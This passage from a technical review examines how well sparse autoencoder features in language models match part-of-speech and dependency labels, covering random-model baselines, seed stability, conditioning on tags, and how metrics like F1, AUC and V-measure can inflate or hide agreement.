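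One can also randomise the language model and train the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared each trained model with its state before training, a copy whose weights were all random, and a copy that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else. They used another language model to describe 100 features from each SAE, and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fired.

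The scores for trained and random models were often similar, particularly for the larger ones. Scores fell to around chance only in a separate control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough for an SAE to find features that look interpretable.

The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on *tasks* has an entropy of zero. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models, where many features responded to one or a few tokens, such as *papers*, *trainers* or *small*. It rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, as we would expect if later layers of trained models represent more abstract properties.

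They did not score these features against parts of speech, but their design would suit a treebank well. An SAE on a fully random model could still detect *the* or *and* well, so its features might match determiners and conjunctions quite closely. It should do much worse on nouns, which have thousands of forms. The copy with trained embeddings would add what the model has learned about similarities between words. Any further improvement in the fully trained model would be better evidence that its layers compute something about a word's part of speech.

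### Do retrained SAEs find the same features?

A match can also be an accident of one training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They paired features one to one across two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

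In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42 per cent of them. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama-3-8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. Bondielli and colleagues used the same model and dictionary size, but their SAEs were trained on the residual stream and these on the output of a multi-layer perceptron, so the figure may not apply exactly to theirs.

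Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. The most frequently firing features tended to appear under every seed, which is encouraging for common tags. However, many features found under only one seed also fired often. In one example, a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as *often* and *sometimes*, had a close counterpart under another seed (similarity 0.97). In another, a feature responded to definite articles and other words in legal language. Its best match had a similarity of only 0.27 and seemed to respond mainly to punctuation and short linking words.

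The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet single-feature probes were about equally accurate at every sample size, and smaller samples sometimes gave better results.

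Similar scores for nouns in two SAEs therefore do not show that they contain the same noun feature. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Different SAEs may be dividing the same region of activation space in different ways, so the differences between them need not be pure noise.

A researcher can use a treebank to check this for a particular tag, such as noun, by taking the best noun feature from each SAE and calculating the Jaccard similarity of the sets of words on which they fire. If two features each fire on 1,000 of the 1,700 nouns in our text and nowhere else, both have an F1 of 0.74, but they could share as few as 300 words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.18.

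## Do features track dependency labels, or only the word classes behind them?

A feature can agree closely with a dependency label without depending on any relation between words, because many labels are largely predictable from the part of speech. In "The dog was chased by the cat", someone who saw only the part-of-speech tags could label both determiners det and the preposition case. The tags are not enough to label the nouns, because *dog* and *cat* are both tagged NOUN, but *dog* is the passive subject and *cat* is an oblique.

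Suppose 800 of the 10,000 words in our text are determiners, and 780 of them have the label det, as do 5 other words. A feature that fires on every determiner and nothing else then has an F1 of 0.98 for det. Features for punctuation and coordinating conjunctions would probably do about as well on the labels punct and cc. The average over all dependency labels can therefore be high even when no feature separates subjects from objects.

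The usual practice of scoring features at single words adds to the problem. A dependency label describes a relation between two words, but a treebank records it on the dependent, along with the head's position. A researcher who scores this way treats nsubj as a property of one noun, much like its part-of-speech tag, and never checks whether the feature responds to the noun's link with a verb.

### Holding the part of speech fixed

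To measure how much information a feature gives about the dependency label beyond what the tag gives, a researcher can compute conditional mutual information as before, but hold the tag fixed instead of the word form. This compares only words with the same tag. A feature that fires on all nouns and nothing else scores zero, because within any one tag it either always fires or never does.

Suppose that 340 of the 1,700 nouns in our text are subjects, along with 415 of the other words, mostly pronouns. The table compares a perfect noun feature with one that fires mainly on nouns that are subjects:

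| | Noun feature | Subject-noun feature |
|---|---|---|
| Firings on nouns that are subjects | 340 | 300 |
| Firings on other nouns | 1,360 | 60 |
| Firings on other words | 0 | 0 |
| Precision for nsubj | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Recall for nsubj | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| F1 for nsubj | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Information about nsubj (bits) | 0.026 | 0.098 |
| Information about nsubj given the tag (bits) | 0 | 0.073 |

The noun feature adds no information about nsubj once we know a word's tag. Without the tag, it provides 0.026 bits, and its F1 is twice the 0.14 that a feature firing on every word would get. The subject-noun feature keeps most of its information when we know the tag, and among nouns it removes 60 per cent of the uncertainty about which ones are subjects.

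Choosing the negative examples carefully has a similar effect. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for people in general, since few random tokens concern people. By the same reasoning, a probe for nsubj needs negative examples that are nouns and pronouns in other roles.

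Conditioning on the tag does not remove every shortcut. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes a feature in Pythia-70M's token embeddings that responds most strongly to plural nouns for people and groups, such as *women*, *voters* and *companies*. Because it is in the token embeddings, the feature cannot depend on context, but nouns for people tend to be subjects more often than nouns for things. If 120 of 300 nouns for people in our text were subjects, compared with 220 of the other 1,400 nouns, a feature for people would remove about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about which nouns are subjects. Conditioning on the word form as well would reduce that 5 per cent to zero.

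A sparse probe can also predict a relation that no single feature represents by combining several features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a model has one direction for red shapes and another for triangles, a linear probe on their sum may appear to reveal a feature for red triangles. Similarly, a probe with two features could predict nsubj fairly well in English by combining a noun feature with a feature for words before the main verb. To rule this out, the researcher would need sentences in which the subject follows the main verb, such as "Down the road ran the dog".

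### Words the model has not reached yet

"The letter arrived" and "The letter was sent" are identical up to *letter*, so a left-to-right model has the same activation at that word in both, and every feature computed from that activation is also the same. But UD labels the word nsubj in the first sentence and nsubj:pass in the second. "The letter box was full" also starts this way, but there *letter* is part of a compound.

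Suppose 100 sentences open with "The letter", and *letter* is an active subject in 70, a passive subject in 20 and part of a compound in 10. A feature must fire on *letter* in all 100 sentences or in none. Its precision on these words cannot exceed 0.7 for nsubj or 0.2 for nsubj:pass, however good the SAE is. Removing the subtypes, so that active and passive subjects both count as nsubj, raises the limit to 0.9.

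The limit matters most for relations whose head comes later in the sentence. English subjects usually come before their verbs and objects after them. In "They buy and sell books", for example, the model has already processed *buy* when it reaches *books*. If features match obj better than nsubj:pass, word order may be the reason.

One remedy is to score the relation at the later word. A treebank records the head of each dependent, so a researcher can work out which verbs have a passive subject and score features at those verbs. At *sent*, the model has processed all the words needed to identify the relation. However, *was* followed by a participle is almost enough to identify it, so a feature for passive verbs would score well without representing which noun is the subject. The passive-verb neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia 6.9B might do well on this test, though it would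 lose precision on phrases such as "the dog chased by the cat", where it fires on *chased* although UD gives that verb no subject.

Another remedy is to score pairs of words. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), a review of research on syntax in language models, describes how probes do this. The researcher joins the activations of two words end to end and trains a classifier to predict their relation. For example, the classifier should predict nsubj for *keys* and *are* in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

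The same method works with SAE features, but it needs its own baseline. When the researcher gives the probe pairs that the treebank links, a noun followed by a verb is usually a subject, and a verb followed by a noun is often an object, so the two tags and their order may predict much of what the probe predicts. If the probe must also find the linked pairs, most candidate pairs are negative examples. "The dog was chased by the cat." has 56 ordered pairs of words, counting the full stop, and only 7 of them link a dependent to its head. Searching for the best pair of features also makes a chance match more likely, since a dictionary of 131,072 features has about 17 billion ordered pairs.

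A researcher could instead use a model such as BERT, which reads in both directions. The activation at *letter* can then reflect *was sent*, so a feature could in principle separate the two kinds of subject, but the result would not apply to Llama or Gemma. With a left-to-right model, one could feed in each sentence twice and score only the second copy, which has the whole sentence before it. A feature that responds to repeated text would fire on nearly every word of that copy and would need separate treatment.

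### Relations in neurons and treebanks

There is little direct evidence on whether SAE features track dependency labels. None of the five empirical studies discussed here scores individual SAE features against UD relations word by word. Each lacks at least one part of that test: SAE features, relation labels, a treebank or word-by-word scoring.

The closest work using treebank labels is by Gurnee and colleagues, who trained sparse probes for 29 dependency labels, but on neurons rather than dictionary features. When they report how F1 changes with the number of neurons, they average over all the labels in a collection, so high scores on det and punct can hide a low score on subjects. Their examination of individual neurons is more useful for this question.

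The verb neuron described earlier, L9.N7566, does not fire on adjectival modifiers, plural root verbs and past participles in some dependency roles, so even among verbs, its firing gives some information about the dependency relation. Much of that information could come from the verb's form, since passives and adjectival modifiers are often participles. Plural root verbs are harder to explain this way, because *chase* in "Dogs chase cats" has the same form as the infinitive in "to chase", and infinitives are among the words on which the neuron fires most reliably. The neuron could be responding to the preceding *to*, though, so a fair test would compare verbs with the same form and similar preceding words.

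*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features and UD treebanks in 23 languages. It is the full paper behind the project page on shared grammatical features mentioned near the start. Its labels are morphological, such as number, gender, tense and case, and do not include dependency relations.

Brinkmann and colleagues also scored whole sentences rather than individual words. They added up the layer 16 activations of all the tokens in each sentence and trained a classifier on the sums. They then estimated which SAE features most affected the classifier's output, kept the top 32 for each label and language, and compared these sets. Up to about half of the features were the same across languages. When they removed the features shared by at least two languages in Llama-3-8B, the classifiers' performance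 fell to 61 per cent.

Case is the label closest to a dependency relation. Kulmizev and Nivre illustrate this with the Finnish sentence *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*, "the dog chased the cat from the room". *Koira* (dog) is nominative because it is the subject, and *kissan* (cat) is accusative because it is the object. Finnish speakers can reorder the words without changing these roles, whereas English marks the roles mainly by position. Kulmizev and Nivre call devices such as case and word order coding properties, and distinguish them from the syntactic structure they partly encode.

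A feature for the nominative may therefore respond to a Finnish word ending rather than to subjects. Adding up the activations makes this hard to check, because the classifier only has to predict something about the whole sentence, without identifying which noun is the subject. A better test would score the same feature on individual words in both languages. If it fired on Finnish subjects in any position and on English subjects without a case ending, neither word order nor case alone could explain the result.

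Brinkmann and colleagues also found that labels that often occur together share features. The average overlap between different labels was 13.9 per cent, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 per cent. They attribute this to languages that mark both properties in one form, such as French *il*. Noun and nsubj probably share features for a similar reason, so the conditional score is necessary.

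### Contrasting sentences

A researcher can also test whether a feature tracks a grammatical property by removing the property from a sentence and checking whether the feature switches off. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 145 linguistic properties in English and Chinese, using SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. For each property, the paper uses 50 sentences that contain it and 50 edited versions that do not. An edit might remove a passive, for example, by replacing *is eaten* with *eats*.

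They scored each feature on two probabilities. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if the feature is on for the original sentence, and let $Z^{(0)}$ be 1 if it is on for the edited version. The probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity are

$$PS = \Pr\left[Z^{(1)}=1 \mid Z^{(0)}=0\right] \qquad PN = \Pr\left[Z^{(0)}=0 \mid Z^{(1)}=1\right]$$

and the overall score is their harmonic mean. Suppose a feature is on for 40 of the 50 original sentences, and stays on for 5 of those 40 after the edit. It is off for all the other edited sentences. Then $PS$ is 35/45, or 0.78, $PN$ is 35/40, or 0.88, and the overall score is 0.82. The averages that Jing and colleagues report for English syntax are close to this example, at 0.79, 0.87 and 0.82.

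These averages are probably too high because they cover only features selected for their high scores, apparently on the same sentences. The firing rule is also unusual because, as printed, it counts a feature as on when its activation is at least its median over the corpus. A feature that is inactive on most of the corpus has a median of zero, so it would count as on for every sentence.

The main difficulty with dependency labels is that the edit changes the words as well as the relation. Replacing *is eaten* with *eats* removes an auxiliary and a participle, so a feature for either word class would switch off. Pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would be more informative, because they contain the same words with the same tags. A feature for subjects should fire on *dog* in the first sentence and on *cat* in the second, but a feature for the second word of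 a sentence would too.

Jing and colleagues also changed the selected features while the model generated text, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. Raising features for linking verbs, such as *is* in "she is tired", made linking verbs more prominent in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for random features. Switching them off made linking verbs less prominent in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for random ones. The researchers suggest that other features may compensate when one is missing. If so, several features contribute to the same property, and a score for the best one will miss what the others contribute.

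### Features for a word in a role

A model may represent subjects without having a feature for subjects in general. It could have separate features for *actor* as a subject, *chef* as a subject, and so on. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested SAE features against labels of this kind.

Their sentences all follow the template "the ⟨subject⟩ will ⟨verb⟩ the ⟨object⟩", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. For language models, they trained SAEs on the activation at the full stop, when the model has processed every word. They then measured how often a feature was more active on a sentence with a given label, such as *actor* as subject, than on a sentence without it. This is essentially the AUC, so chance is 50 per cent. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored between 94 and 98 per cent on three language models and between 73 and 93 per cent on three embedding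 models.

Those scores are easier to reach than they look. A feature that fires whenever *actor* appears anywhere in the sentence would always fire when *actor* is the subject. If the object is drawn evenly from the same 77 occupations, the feature would also fire on only about 1.3 per cent of sentences with a different subject. It would score about 99 per cent on *actor* as subject, even though it does not distinguish subjects from objects. Comparing only sentences that contain *actor* would fix this, because the feature would then score 50 per cent.

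Other results in the paper are better evidence that the activations distinguish roles. Linear probes on the activations at the full stop predicted the subject and the object with high accuracy. If the activations encoded only which two occupations appeared, a probe for the subject would have to guess between them. But the subject is always the second word and the object the sixth, so the probes may depend on position.

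Zhang and McCoy propose that a model multiplies a vector for each word by a vector for its role and adds up the results:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a word, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ forms a table of all the products of their entries. $\mathrm{vec}$ turns that table into a list, which $W$ and $b$ map to the model's activation $h$. The approximation explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the language models and more than 90 per cent in the embedding models.

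If this is roughly right, the best single feature for nsubj could have very low recall even though the model represents subjects systematically. The template needs only 159 word-role pairs, but 5,000 nouns in 10 roles would need 50,000. A dictionary might have features for the common pairs and none for the rest. A researcher could test this by scoring features separately against *dog* as subject and *dog* as object, then checking whether the decoder directions differ in the same way for other nouns.

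### The number of a subject

English verbs agree with their subjects, so a model has to track whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how Pythia-70M does this, using pairs of constructed sentences such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees". They kept features whose activations differed between singular and plural subjects with a Cliff's delta above 0.7 or below −0.7, which corresponds to an AUC of at least 0.85 in one direction or the other. They then swapped a feature's value between the two sentences and measured how the model's preference changed across 367 pairs of singular and plural verbs.

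The features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found on the nouns themselves mark plural nouns, not plural subjects. The most important ones appear in the embeddings or in the first multi-layer perceptron, which in Pythia receives no information from other tokens. These must therefore respond the same way to *dogs* whether it is a subject or an object. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb. A feature can therefore match the label for plural nouns without measurably affecting verb agreement.

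Information about the subject appears at later words. One feature, which Solinsky and Pakhomov label 4:attn:429, is active throughout the clause that follows a plural main subject. In "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active from *that* onwards. The feature also affects which verb form the model favours. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with *mother*, and removing the feature from *mother* made the model favour singular verbs more strongly. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the feature carries the number of the main subject forward and sometimes interferes with agreement inside the clause.

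Scoring this feature against nsubj at the dependent would be misleading. Its firings on *that*, *out* and *woods* would all be false positives, and a firing on *he* would count as correct only because *he* is the subject of a different verb. A researcher could derive a more suitable label from the treebank's recorded heads and grammatical number, marking each word between a subject and its verb by whether the upcoming verb has a plural subject. The feature should match that label much better.

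Solinsky and Pakhomov also looked for something like nsubj in the attention mechanism, where a relation between two words might be easier to find. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much information passes between them. They expected the subject's key and the query at the end of the prompt to share a feature for the subject relation.

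They tested one attention head that carried much of the information about plural subjects, removing each of the 1,024 SAE features from its query vector in turn. About 11.0 per cent of these removals weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half, compared with 11.6 per cent of removals along random directions. The SAE therefore isolated the relation no better than chance. They suspect that query and key vectors contain too little information for such a large dictionary to be useful, so the head may still depend on the subject relation in a form that this SAE did not separate.

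## Which scoring choices inflate or hide agreement?

Suppose a researcher scores features A and B on a test set in which half the words are nouns, instead of 17 per cent. A's F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.64, while B's rises from 0.57 to 0.85. B now looks like a much better noun feature than A, although neither feature has changed.

### Class balance

The reason is the false positive rate, the share of words without the label on which a feature fires. A fires on 90 of the 8,300 words that are not nouns, or 1.1 per cent. B fires on 2,385 of them, or 28.7 per cent. If $\pi$ is the share of nouns, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

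$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R+f\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

The fraction $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is the number of other words for each noun. It is 4.9 in our text and 1 in the balanced set. Balancing therefore removes about four fifths of the false positives for each noun, which helps B a great deal and A hardly at all. The next table shows F1 for labels of different frequency, with each feature's recall and false positive rate held fixed:

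| Share of words with the label | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 17 per cent | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 21 per cent | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 50 per cent | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The two features score equally when about 21 per cent of the examples are positive. In the grammatical tasks of Gurnee and colleagues, the share was about 20 per cent, so a small change in sampling could reverse the ranking of a pair like this one.

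Balancing the test data is different from giving the classes equal weight in training. Training weights change which words a probe predicts as nouns, but they leave the test text as it was. Either can be sensible, as long as the final precision refers to ordinary text. If a paper reports only a balanced precision $P_b$ and a recall, a reader can often recover the rest:

$$f = \frac{R(1-P_b)}{P_b} \qquad P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}$$

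For B, a balanced precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.95 give a false positive rate of about 0.29 and a precision of 0.40 on our text. This conversion is valid only if the negative examples are a random sample of the other words. If the researcher chose difficult negatives, for example only verbs, the false positive rate will not apply to running text.

### The same two features under five measures

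Several measures besides F1 are in common use. Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard similarity between the words on which the feature fires and the words with the label. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of words without the label on which the feature does not fire. AUC equals balanced accuracy when it is computed only from whether the feature fired. The correlation between firing and the label is the Matthews correlation given earlier.

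| Measure | A, 17 per cent nouns | B, 17 per cent nouns | A, half nouns | B, half nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| IoU | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

On the original text, A does better on three of the five measures and B on the other two, but B does better on all five when the text is balanced. Balanced accuracy and AUC do not change because they weight recall and the false positive rate equally, however rare the label is. Using them on ordinary text therefore has much the same effect as balancing the data.

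The choice between balanced accuracy and F1 matters most for rare labels. Suppose a feature fires on 95 of the 100 words with some label, and on 200 of the other 9,900 words. Its balanced accuracy is 0.96, but two thirds of its firings are wrong and its F1 is 0.48.

Two papers could report "AUC" for the same features and rank them in opposite orders, because the name of a measure may not specify what is being predicted from what. A scores higher than B on the AUC in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which measures how well a word's category predicts firing. B scores higher on the usual AUC, which measures how well firing predicts the category.

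The choice between F1 and IoU is less important. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that F1 always rises with IoU, so the two put any set of features in the same order:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

F1 and IoU can still rank dictionaries differently when averaged over labels. Suppose dictionary A has an F1 of 0.60 on each of two labels, while dictionary B has 1.00 on one and 0.15 on the other. A has the higher average F1 (0.60 against 0.58), but B has the higher average IoU (0.54 against 0.43).

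### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a general way to decide which measures to trust. They noticed that evaluations that look very different often compute a score from the same two kinds of list, one of a unit's activations (a unit may be a neuron or an SAE feature) and one recording where some concept is present. They fitted the methods of 19 studies into this framework, which separates the choice of measure from the source of the labels, the dataset, and whether the labels apply to whole texts, single tokens or parts of an image.

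They then proposed two tests. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the correct labels for a unit. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. Both changes make the labels a worse description of the unit, so a reliable measure should give a lower score each time. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of the tests.

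Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 20 words in our text that carry a rare label, so that every measure starts at 1. The first two columns of figures below give its scores after each change. The last two give the share of real units whose score fell in the experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, averaged over eight settings in vision and language models:

| Measure | Example, half the labels gone | Example, labels doubled | Real units with lower score, half gone | Real units with lower score, doubled |
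|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.998 | 23.8% | 70.4% |

This table uses the same names for measures as the text so far. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction, so their "recall" is precision here and their "precision" is recall. Their verdict on "recall" therefore applies to precision in this table. Their "inverse" AUC and "inverse" balanced accuracy are the ordinary AUC and balanced accuracy above.

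Precision does not detect when a label is too broad. A feature for plural nouns has perfect precision for nouns, and would have perfect precision for a label covering every word. Recall misses the opposite error, a label that is too narrow. Balanced accuracy and AUC fail the missing-labels test for rare concepts, because deleting half the labels adds only ten false positives among nearly 10,000 words, which hardly changes the false positive rate. For a feature that fires on all 1,700 nouns, the same deletion would lower balanced accuracy to 0.95, which is easy to notice. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that most failures came from concepts that are rare in the data, and point out that SAE training encourages features to fire rarely.

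F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and one version of the area under the precision-recall curve passed. The difference between a feature's average activation with and without the label failed the missing-labels test. Gurnee and colleagues used this difference to shortlist neurons, where it does less harm because they then used a probe's F1 to judge the chosen neurons.

The choice of inputs can also make a good measure unreliable. Many evaluations of automatically written explanations take half their examples from a unit's strongest activations and half at random. Correlation passed both tests on an ordinary sample, but on this kind of sample its score fell for only 60 per cent of real units after the labels doubled. A sample rich in strong activations contains few labelled words on which the unit is inactive, so scoring on it is similar to measuring precision alone.

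In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they already knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.81, recall 0.80, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67. Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 despite failing a test. Correlation probably did better because it uses the strength of each activation, while F1 needs a firing threshold that may not suit every unit. That advantage could be smaller for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most words.

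Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient. F1 and correlation pass both tests, but whether A or B scores higher on either metric still depends on the share of nouns in the test set.

### When any feature in a group counts

Since Bondielli and colleagues count a word as covered when any feature in the group fires, adding features can never lower coverage. Take 60 features that have nothing to do with grammar, each of which fires on a random 5 per cent of words, independently of the others. The share of nouns that the group covers is

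$$1-0.95^{60} = 0.954$$

At least one of the group's 60 features also fires on 95 per cent of verbs, symbols and words in every other category. For nouns, the group's precision is 0.17 and its F1 is 0.29, the same as for a feature that fires on every word. Requiring at least two features to fire does not solve the problem, because two or more still fire on 81 per cent of words.

The number of unrelated features needed to cover a label by chance depends on how often they fire. If each fires on 10 per cent of words, 29 are enough to cover 95 per cent of any label, while at 1 per cent it takes 299. Most SAE features fire much less often than that. If 100 of 131,072 features are active on a typical word, 60 average features would cover less than 5 per cent of nouns. Chance coverage is therefore mainly a problem when a group contains frequent features or very many rare ones.

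The same coverage is therefore stronger evidence for a small group of features than for a large one. The four features for coordinating conjunctions could reach 95 per cent coverage by chance only if each fired on more than half of all words, whereas the 81 adjective features could reach it if each fired on just 3.6 per cent of words.

Bondielli and colleagues add features to each group until its coverage on the training text reaches 0.95, so that figure is also not a finding. The groups' behavior on other words is more informative. Their distinctiveness score averaged 0.27 on new text, compared with the 0.06 expected if every group fired equally often on every tag. The groups are therefore far from random, although their precision is low.

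A simple check subtracts the group's firing rate on other words from its coverage of the label, which gives zero for the 60 unrelated features. A stricter check compares each group with random groups of the same size whose features fire about as often.

### Averages over labels

The classifier that Bondielli and colleagues trained on their selected features has an accuracy of 0.89 and a macro F1 of 0.81, which conceal the low precision, mentioned earlier, on three rare tags:

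| Tag | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTJ | 1,860 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| SYM | 281 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| X | 331 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| All words or tags | 177,410 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

From these figures, we estimate that the classifier tags about 2,100 words as X, only about 290 of them correctly. The three tags are rare, but wrong uses of them make up about a quarter of all the classifier's errors. Average recall would hide this problem because recall on these tags is about as high as on the rest.

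This classifier has high recall and low precision on every rare tag, which we would expect if training gave all tags equal total weight. Bondielli and colleagues used balanced weights for their separate yes-or-no probes, but they do not specify the weights for this classifier. If the weights are the cause, the low precision is partly due to the classifier rather than the features.

The split sizes support the earlier suspicion that these scores were computed on training text. According to *English GUM*, Grew's summary page for the treebank, the test split has only 1,464 sentences, so 177,410 words would average 121 per sentence. Subtracting the test and development splits leaves 11,314 training sentences, which would average 15.7 words each, much closer to the corpus average of just under 18.

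If the classifier was also trained on these words, even its precision of 0.14 for X may be too high. Macro F1 is five points lower under cross-validation, while accuracy is only two points lower, which suggests that performance on new text falls most for the rare tags.

### One feature per label, or many?

Part-of-speech induction posed a similar scoring problem long before SAEs. An algorithm sorts words into unnamed clusters without using any tags, and the researcher then has to decide which cluster corresponds to which tag. *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) compared the measures in use by applying them to seven systems.

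Many-to-one accuracy gives each cluster the tag that is most common among its words, and several clusters may share a tag. One-to-one accuracy allows at most one cluster for each tag, and words in any leftover cluster count as errors. V-measure avoids the mapping. It is the harmonic mean of two quantities, homogeneity $h$ and completeness $c$:

$$h = 1-\frac{H(T \mid C)}{H(T)} \qquad c = 1-\frac{H(C \mid T)}{H(C)} \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

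Here $T$ is the tag and $C$ is the cluster. Homogeneity is high if each cluster contains few tags, and completeness is high if each tag falls into few clusters.

Suppose a text has 100 words, of which 40 are nouns (half of them plural), 30 are verbs and 30 are determiners:

| Clusters | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each tag | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Singular nouns, plural nouns, verbs, determiners | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
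| Nouns with verbs, determiners | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One for each of the 100 words | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Many-to-one accuracy gives the ideal clusters the same score as putting each word in its own cluster. One-to-one accuracy counts a sensible split of nouns into singular and plural as 20 errors, so that split scores only ten points higher than clusters that mix nouns with verbs.

Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. Many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85 per cent as they raised the number of clusters to 200, and it reached 100 per cent with one word per cluster. One-to-one accuracy peaked at about 25 to 30 clusters, well below the number of tags, and then mostly fell. Choosing each cluster's tag on half the corpus and scoring the other half gave zero for single-word clusters. But up to 200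 clusters, this held-out accuracy was almost identical to ordinary many-to-one accuracy, so scoring on new text does not by itself remove the advantage of having more clusters.

They recommend V-measure as the best general choice because it was more stable as the number of clusters changed. But single-word clusters still scored 35 per cent on it. V-measure also equals mutual information divided by the average of the two entropies, the symmetric score that Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman criticise as biased. Another solution is to fix the number of clusters in advance. Ammar, Dyer and Smith set it to 12 and reported V-measure in *Conditional Random Field Autoencoders for Unsupervised Structured Prediction* (2014).

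Scoring an SAE involves the same choice, since taking one feature per tag resembles one-to-one matching and pooling every feature that mostly fires on nouns resembles many-to-one. The gap between coverage and board reconstruction in the chess dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. A dictionary of 131,072 features can hold far more single-word features than a system with 200 clusters can, so a many-to-one score means little unless the researcher limits the number of features per tag.

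V-measure cannot be applied directly to dictionary features, because it requires each word to belong to one cluster, and a word activates many features. Assigning each word to its most active feature would make V-measure usable, but it would discard the word's other activations.

The tagset also affects the score. When Christodoulopoulos and colleagues merged 17 tags into 13, scores fell because the systems had found distinctions, such as those between kinds of punctuation, that the coarser tags did not record. An SAE feature for plural nouns is at the same disadvantage when the labels are UD's 17 tags, which do not separate singular from plural nouns.

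### Scores against known features

With a real language model, nobody can tell whether low agreement comes from the SAE, the measure or the treebank's categories. *SynthSAEBench* removes that uncertainty by using artificial activations, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know which directions are present and when each one is active. About 34 of the 16,384 directions are active in an average sample. Some directions are subordinate to others, as a breed is to *dog*, and can be active only when the more general direction is.

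The benchmark uses both kinds of matching. For one score, the Hungarian algorithm pairs SAE features with true directions one to one to maximise total similarity, and the score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. The paper calls this score MCC, for mean correlation coefficient, which readers can easily confuse with the Matthews correlation. Precision, recall and F1 use the matching described earlier, which lets several SAE features share one true direction. A separate uniqueness score is the number of different directions matched, divided by the number of SAE features.

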